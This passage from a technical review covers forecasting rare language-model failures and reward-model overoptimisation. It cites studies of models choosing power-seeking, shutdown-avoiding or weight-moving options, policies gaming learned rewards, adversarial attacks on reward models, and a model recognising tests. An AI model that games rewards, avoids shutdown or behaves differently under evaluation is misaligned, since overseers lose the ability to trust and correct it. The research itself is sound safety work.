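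Repeated sampling measures p directly but is expensive when p is small. Jones and colleagues mostly used a cheaper substitute, the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence showing the behaviour, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. They then converted each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a line fitted to scores never predicts a probability above 1.

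### Extending a line through the highest scores

The forecast uses only the ten highest scores in the test. If the test has m queries, about a fraction i/m of all queries should score at least as high as the ith highest score. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction against the score and extend it to rarer queries. They call this the Gumbel-tail method. It assumes an exponential tail, the case γ = 0 in the limit theorems of the previous section.

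If one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.0001, the score rises by 0.41 between these two points. The line adds another 0.41 for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 | forecast |
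| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 0.065 | forecast |

A straight line through the logarithms of the probabilities themselves would multiply p by 100 at each step and would give p = 100 at one query in a million, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test, and in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-1,000 point comes from a single query. If that query had an elicitation probability of 0.0003, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would be 0.06 instead of 0.017. If it had a probability of 0.00003, the forecast would be 0.003.

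Many queries with small elicitation probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If the line in the example holds and the model answers each query once, 100,000 queries have about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, and a million have about a 70 per cent chance. Even on the worst query in that million, the model would typically fail only about 7 times in 100.

### How accurate the forecasts were

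Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For the misuse tests, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. The researchers divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which makes −ln p lognormal.

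A second set of tests concerned misaligned actions. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to one application, such as legal advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions under each prompt. Of these questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about moving its own weights or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

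The table gives the average log error, where log error is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value. An error of 1 means the forecast is too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
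| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 means missing by a factor of about 50. The forecast of the highest misuse probability was within a factor of ten in 72 per cent of cases, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The error fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest misuse probability in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline.

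The errors for misaligned actions are small partly because some cases were easy to forecast, since the test had already found a prompt that made the misaligned answer likely. When no test prompt had raised that answer's probability above 0.5, the average absolute error in forecasting its highest probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

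Testing for one fixed sentence is another limitation, because a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. In a smaller misuse test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts for deployments of up to 10,000 queries had a log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest elicitation probability in the test would not be exceeded.

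### Curved tails and missing kinds of query

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast's error into three main parts, one of which is noise from having only a few high scores. With ten scores, this noise tends to make the line too steep and the forecast too high, which is consistent with the low share of underestimates. In the example, when the deployment is ten times the size of the test, a worst query with a true elicitation probability of 0.002 would typically get a forecast near 0.005.

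The second part comes from curvature. If the scores have a heavier tail than an exponential, the line runs too low, and if they approach an upper limit, it runs too high. The third part arises when a rare, high-scoring kind of query is missing from the test but appears in deployment. The line gives no information about those queries, just as the log of routine losses in the previous section gave none about a destroyed database.

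Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real messages, using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The behaviour they measured was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. These tests had only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores were almost a quarter of the sample and may not have been in the tail. For a similar score on one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. The direction of the error therefore depends on both the size of the test and the behaviour.

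Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made the worst leaks far less likely. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without it, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

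### Estimating rare outputs by searching for them

Extrapolation does not require producing the failure. The alternative is to make failures common in the test and then correct the estimate for their increased frequency. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low probability estimation as the task of estimating how often a model's output has some property, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never produce such an output.

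The main tool was importance sampling, which draws inputs x from a distribution q that favours the rare failure, instead of from the real distribution P. Each failure then counts as P(x)/q(x). If q makes an input 10,000 times more common than it is under P, a failure on that input counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every failing input, but a poor choice of q makes it very noisy.

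Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to numbers inside the model and calculates how often numbers drawn from it would produce the output. One version splits each recorded set of numbers into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so that n samples give n² artificial ones. They tested models with one to four layers, estimating the chance of a single output token whose true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true values. Importance sampling did best, and the recombination method also beat random sampling.

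The ranking may not hold where failures are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Their experiments also drew each input token independently, whereas the tokens in real queries depend on one another.

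Later work covers longer outputs and smaller budgets:

- Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of a single query by sampling from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, and then reweighting. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but requires access to the model's weights.
- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a small probability into a chain of larger ones. Six successive steps that each have a probability of one in ten, for example, give one in a million.
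- *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies the structure of rare outputs, to help developers predict and control them.

Angell and colleagues' method could replace the fixed sentence in the Gumbel-tail forecast. They also found that harmless rewording often changed a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so a single query can mislead. Using their estimates for 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst case among the other 70 per cent well. But this deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split puts versions of the same request in both, so the prediction was much easier than forecasting a deployment 100 times larger than the test set.

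### When deployment queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this in the password game. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment contained the other kinds.

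Real traffic seems to change less than this from one model to the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with one OpenAI model and generated the next reply with its successor. They compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 predicted and 35.2 observed. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. The change in conversations alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

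This supports the assumption for misbehaviour that is common enough to count. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a million simulated conversations have a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. For rarer failures, overall similarity between old and new traffic does not guarantee that their extreme scores are similar. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still differ by any chosen amount in their one-in-n score, if n is large enough. In their construction, only two queries in every n come from a new, high-scoring kind. When n is one million and the scores differ by 5, the divergence is at most 0.00002 nats.

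Another problem with artificial tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. This doesn't prove that the model changes its behaviour, but if it does, adding more artificial queries of the same kind will not correct the forecast.

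### Rarer failures and more harmful ones

In the worked example, the one-in-100,000 query causes the same failure as the one-in-100 query, only more often. The elicitation probability doesn't measure how much harm the failure does. Suppose one failure occurs in 1 in 1,000 queries and does 10 units of harm, while another occurs in 1 in 10 million and does a million units. The second is 10,000 times rarer, but its average harm per query is ten times higher. A forecast for the first failure would not reveal the second, which needs its own definition and scores.

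Forecasting severity requires a measure that keeps rising as the outcome gets worse. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability that a response's severity r reaches a threshold τ:

P(r ≥ τ)

Eshra and colleagues raise the severity threshold τ in steps, each time generating new prompts from those that produced the most severe responses. They measure severity by how long and repetitive a response is, since both are easy to count and stand in for wasted computation. The prompts are constructed mathematically, not collected from users, so the researchers warn against reading the probabilities as failure rates in deployment.

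Harm to people or property is harder to grade. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge that gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. An answer that enables a minor fraud and one that enables a disaster can both score 1, so even a perfect forecast of these scores would not distinguish between the two answers.

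## How reward models score responses unlike their training data

Unlike a temperature forecaster, which learns from measured temperatures, a reward model infers its scores from people's choices between pairs of responses. These choices determine small score differences fairly well but large ones poorly. This matters because training pushes the policy towards scores higher than any in the comparison data.

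### What comparisons determine

Suppose a reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the choice the person made.

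A reward model's fit depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses being compared, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so even adding 5 to the score of every answer to just one prompt wouldn't affect the fit. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) chose one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by shifting each model's scores until the base policy's responses averaged 0.

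The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the higher-scored one. An upset is a comparison in which a person chooses the lower-scored response.

| Score gap | Preference for the higher-scored response | Expected upsets in 1,000 comparisons | Loss if there is no upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 47 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 2.5 | 0.0025 |
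| 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

Only upsets, in which someone prefers the lower-scored response, can distinguish a score gap of 6 from a gap of 10. If 100 people compared the same two responses, the chance of seeing no upset would be 78 per cent with a gap of 6 and 99.5 per cent with a gap of 10. Most datasets contain just one or a few judgments per pair. Without upsets, widening the gap always lowers the loss, but going from 6 to 10 lowers it by less than 0.003. The final gap then depends largely on how long training lasts and how strongly it penalises large weights.

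Most large gaps between scores come from adding up smaller ones. If response A scores 3 above B and B scores 3 above C, then A scores 6 above C, even if nobody compared A with C. Adding gaps this way is an assumption of the formula, and the data may contain no direct test of it.

The loss also sets no ceiling on scores. Normalisation layers may impose one, but nothing ties it to the scores of the training responses.

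### How training leaves the comparison data behind

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to use a reward model, draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the base policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two responses averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt will seldom contain a response that scores as high as the best of 1,000 for that prompt.

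Reinforcement learning can move much further from the base policy because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If proxy scores are normally distributed, a divergence of K nats can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. At 50 nats, the average response could score 10 standard deviations above the old mean. The base policy would produce a response that good about once in 10^23 attempts, so no comparison dataset would contain one. In practice, proxy scores eventually rose roughly in proportion to √KL, although a straight line did not fit them well.

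### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and then optimised a policy against each proxy. Because the labels never favoured the lower-scoring response, the researchers had to rescale the proxies' scores afterwards so that the differences between scores matched realistic preference rates.

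As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the base level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n sampling using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

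Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Random errors in the proxy cannot by themselves explain the fall if they are normally distributed and independent of quality. A response chosen for its high proxy score is then still better than average, but by less than the score suggests. If the errors vary as much as quality does, half of any increase in the proxy reward reflects higher quality. Errors with heavier tails can have a different effect, as the next section explains. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example,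 if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization and similar methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and the policy's probabilities imply a score for each response, proportional to ln(P(x)/Q(x)). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under weak KL constraints, quality often peaked after the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The implied scores of smaller models also depended more on length, which suggests that models with less capacity extrapolate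 from simpler features.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not describe the effect with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In their model, gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, so the data give no information about any other response. The most that a policy can do is to find the best response among those compared, and the best of 2M normal values is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget of K nats separately limits the gain to √(2K). Together, these give

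gain in gold reward ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. With p = 1, the limit set by the data is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37 per cent. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

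To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks. A line in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, one in √M 80.3 per cent and one in M itself 57.1 per cent. The results show that returns diminish sharply but barely separate the first two formulas. The advantage of √(ln M) was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels, although the fits were slightly worse.

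This revision explains why the gold reward stops rising better than it explains why it falls. In the model, a response outside the data is only average, so a policy that chooses such responses loses its gains but does no worse than the base policy. Under Gao and colleagues' formulas, the gold reward can fall below that level. The experiments also did not use human preferences or train a policy. They selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged language model, whereas training can lead a system to write responses that its base policy would almost never produce.

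### Accuracy on unsupported responses

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a proxy reward model's accuracy as the policy's responses moved away from the comparisons the proxy was trained on, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a separate model to predict each next token in the responses from that dataset. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained a token to which this model gave almost no probability, in practice less than 1 in 10,000. They then paired each response from policy training with the base policy's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold reward model agreed on which was better.

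Over three training runs, the proxy was right on 72 to 76 per cent of the pairs with supported responses, about the same as on ordinary test data. It was right on 58 to 62 per cent of the pairs with unsupported responses, where guessing would give 50. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from selection. Later responses come from a policy that has already learned to score highly, and responses selected for high scores tend to be overrated even when they are familiar.

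Their remedy changes the value estimate, which predicts the final score from a partly written response. The estimate for a next token a after the text s becomes

- the usual estimate, if the token is supported;
- a fixed minimum below every possible value, if it is not.

The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens, while the estimates for supported tokens keep their usual meaning. A KL penalty is less precise because it discourages every change from the base policy, including changes towards responses the reward model can score accurately. The next-token predictor and the reward model share one network, so the method adds little computation.

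The gold reward kept rising under this method with proxies of three sizes, but eventually fell under standard training and most of the alternatives. The method also worked at KL divergences where a KL penalty had already failed. In another test, with GPT-4o judging in place of humans, the policy's win rate against the base policy rose from 57.5 per cent halfway through training to 61.5 per cent at the end. Under standard training, it fell from 50.8 to 46.8 per cent.

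Support thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million worked well, but progress was slower with thresholds ten times higher or lower than that range. Dai and colleagues note that a new prompt may have no supported answer. The method also cannot correct a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences from familiar responses.

### Searching for high-scoring poor responses

Developers can also look for the reward model's errors before a policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. For a target model R₁ and a second model R₂, the policy maximises

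R₁ − λR₂

where λ is about 10, as long as R₁ stays above the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt. The large weight on R₂ favours responses that are actually bad over ones that both models like to different degrees.

The search succeeded against three leading reward models. An attack counted as successful if the target model scored the attack's response above one that the judges considered better. By human judgment, attacks succeeded in 100 per cent of cases against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83 per cent against NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and 79 per cent against NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Simply overoptimizing a policy against each model succeeded in 18 to 24 per cent of cases. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model gave high scores to long texts with gibberish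 in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the comparison data, each labeled as worse than an ordinary response, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same search no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The full procedure took about three times as much computing as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

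Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent, so ordinary test accuracy barely reflected the improvement. The search also misses responses that both reward models overrate. Methods that use disagreement between models as a warning have the same weakness.

### When learned rewards extrapolate correctly

A learned reward sometimes correctly ranks outcomes that exceed the best example in its data. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each moment of a demonstration, and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. T-REX trains this network on pairs of clips using the Bradley–Terry formula, then trains a new policy to maximise the learned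 reward.

The researchers used 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents for each of eight Atari games. The table shows the best demonstration's score, the new policy's average score in the best of three training runs, and how closely the learned reward tracked the true score when play surpassed every demonstration.

| Game | Best demonstration | New policy | Learned reward beyond the demonstrations |
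|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | accurate |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | weak |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | weak |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | weak |

Summing the rewards from individual moments probably helps to explain the successes. A very good game has a higher total than any demonstration, but many of its moments can resemble moments in the training data. A reward model that gives one score to a whole text does not have this advantage. Brown and colleagues also put each reward through a sigmoid before training the policy, which caps how much any single moment can contribute.

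A policy can earn a high game score even when its learned reward is wrong. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the policy still found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied failures on three simulated robot tasks. They trained reward models on more than 52,000 comparisons per task, and the models ranked 93 to 98 per cent of new test pairs correctly. Policies trained on these rewards still did badly. In one task, where a robot arm had to reach a target, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 10 per cent of trials, compared with 83 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. The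 first policy scored higher on the learned reward (45.0 compared with 3.4) but lower on the true reward (−42.7 compared with −5.6), so the failure came from the learned reward and not from poor optimisation.

The failing arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward increased with the speed of one joint, which has no effect on the true reward. This error barely affected accuracy on the test pairs, but it dominated the score once the policy moved the joint fast enough. Removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy and kept it closer to the training data, although it raised test accuracy only slightly. In some other experiments by Tien and colleagues, reward models with higher accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse policies.

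Another robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, and the learned reward depended on the signed distance to the mouth instead of the absolute distance. Five centimetres in front of the mouth, both rules give a reward of −5. Five centimetres behind it, the correct reward is still −5, but the signed rule gives +5, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the head. A few comparisons that include spoons behind the head could reveal this error, which tests on approaches from the front cannot detect.

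Tien and colleagues therefore recommend data that cover more of what a policy might do, including new comparisons collected as it changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Under this formula, four rounds let the policy move four times as far before the gold reward peaks, and the peak is four times as high. The estimate must fail for very large k, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. It also assumes that the judges can still tell good responses from bad ones when the responses are unlike any they have seen.

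## Heavy-tailed reward errors and capped rewards

A reward model can make enormous errors on unfamiliar responses. Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty still protects the true objective when a few errors are this large, and proved that the answer depends on the tail of the error distribution. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. They call the worst case catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In that case, the proxy reward grows without limit while utility ends up no higher than under the base policy.

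### Why a KL penalty fails under heavy-tailed error

The proof constructs a policy that differs from the base policy in only one way: it produces extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often. Choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of a score above t to c/t. Each of these responses scores more than t, so the average score rises by about c or more. If the chance of exceeding t was q before and is p afterwards, the divergence from the base policy is

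KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If t = 1,000,000 and c = 10, then p is 1 in 100,000. If the old chance was 1/t², or 1 in a trillion, these responses have become ten million times more common. The first term is 0.00001 × ln(10,000,000), or about 0.00016, and the second is about −0.00001, so the KL divergence is about 0.00015 nats. Scores above t average two million under this power law, so the mean score rises by about 20.

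With an exponential tail of mean 1, the old probability q was e^(−1,000,000). The logarithm of p/q is then about a million, and the same change adds about 10 nats of KL divergence.

| Tail of the proxy reward | Cost at t = 1 million | Rise in the mean | Cost at t = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, P(U > x) = x^(−2) | 0.00015 nats | 20 | 0.0000002 nats |
| Lognormal, logarithm with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.0009 nats | 11 | 0.000002 nats |
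| Exponential, mean 1 | 10 nats | 10 | 10 nats |

The penalty is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/q). It shrinks towards zero as t rises if ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, which is the broad definition of a heavy tail. The lognormal meets this condition, so it fails too, even though its γ is 0.

In the exponential case, shifting the whole distribution upwards achieves the same gain with less divergence. Raising the mean by 10 then takes a divergence of 7.6 nats. But no policy can raise the mean of an exponential by even 0.02 with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for a light-tailed quantity, a small divergence allows only a small change in the mean. If utility is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore gain 20 points of proxy reward while its utility hardly changes.

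A stronger penalty doesn't help. With β = 1,000, the policy in the first row incurs a penalty of 0.15 for a gain of 20, and choosing a larger t could reduce the penalty further. The result also applies to language models because a model writes by appending tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts therefore corresponds to some policy.

### Why it works when errors are light-tailed and independent

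When an optimal policy exists, it multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the reward U is the sum of utility V and error X, this factor equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If error and utility are independent, the error factor has the same average at every level of utility, so it cancels in the rescaling. The probability of getting a response with a given level of utility is then the same as it would be with a perfect reward model.

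Suppose utility and error are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy raises average utility and average error by 2 each, with a KL divergence of 4 nats. With a perfect reward model, the same rise in utility would require only 2 nats, so half the divergence goes toward increasing error. Utility still keeps rising as β falls, and Kwa and colleagues prove that it rises without limit if utility has no upper limit. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the average of e^(U/β) is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

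Selecting responses by score gives the same contrast. Suppose utility is normal with standard deviation 1, and only responses with a proxy reward of at least 10 are kept. If the error is also normal with standard deviation 1, the remaining responses have an average utility of about 5. If the error instead follows the power law in the table, their average utility is about 0.2, and it falls to 0.02 when the threshold rises to 100. Because utility and error are independent and only the error is heavy-tailed in this second case, a very large proxy reward usually comes from a very large error.

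Kwa and colleagues simulated this with best-of-n sampling for n up to 65,536. They gave utility a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so utility accounted for most of the variation in ordinary responses. With normal errors, utility rose steadily with n. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it rose at first and then fell, and in five of six combinations it began falling at an n of about 100 to 1,000. Developers can easily reach values this large, so the theorem is relevant well before its limit.

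*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for particular families of distributions. In these families, optimising a proxy stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

### Tests on two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

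The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on text that Llama wrote. Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimator, a standard formula for γ, gave about 0.20 at the high end. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail and gave more weight to the Llama text, since no developer would start from a policy that writes random tokens.

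The Hill estimate is weak evidence for or against a heavy tail. It averages ln(x/u) over the scores x above a threshold u, so it is always positive, and adding a constant to every score changes it. A score 1 point above a threshold of 5 contributes 0.18. If 10 is added to both the score and the threshold, it contributes only 0.06. Reward scores have no natural zero, so there is no correct constant.

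Because sampling cannot reach the far tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.2377 on Starling and had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama, far too low for it ever to appear by chance.

They then considered a policy that writes this sequence 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its divergence is 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7), or 13.35 nats. They put the gain in average reward at 0.02571, using a base score of 0.3329. But those scores give

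0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0190

The published figure would be correct for a base score of −0.3329, so a minus sign may be missing. The conclusion is the same with either number. With 13.35 nats, a policy could instead always write a response from the best 1 in 630,000, which would raise the reward far more. Such an improbable sequence would have to score about 13,000 points above average to raise the average reward by 1 point using only 0.1 nats.

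This is good evidence that the search found no catastrophic case in Starling, but the search could have missed a sequence. A light-tailed score is also only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error. Both reward models are old and small by current standards.

### Newer reward models and a different penalty

Later work suggests that reward scores are light-tailed for ordinary text but not for text from a policy trained to attack the reward model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They also trained a small policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model received the policy's token IDs directly, without the prompt, so the policy could earn high scores for nonsense. Under a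 KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier right tail than a normal distribution. Another reward model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell.

A distribution can have a heavier tail than the normal and still be light-tailed, as the exponential is. The measurement also describes the policy during the attack, while the theorem is about the scores of responses from the base policy. The measurement does show that training can create a longer tail than random sampling would suggest.

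Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) measured tails separately for each of 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that the tails varied widely. A plot that pools all prompts could therefore hide a few unusual ones. However, they rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. In extreme value theory, such tails end at a finite point and have γ below zero, so these estimates cannot reveal a power law.

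Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily. The version of order 2 is

D₂(P‖Q) = ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x)

For the power-law policy in the table, the rare responses contribute p²/q = 100 to the sum, so the penalty is ln 101, or 4.6 nats, instead of 0.00015. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this kind of divergence also limits the gain in reward if the tail shrinks at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to a scale factor, for some θ above zero. That condition excludes power laws. If γ were 0.8, for example, even the order-2 penalty for the same change would be only about 0.003 nats. Higher-order penalties protect against heavier tails, but none helps when the mean is infinite.

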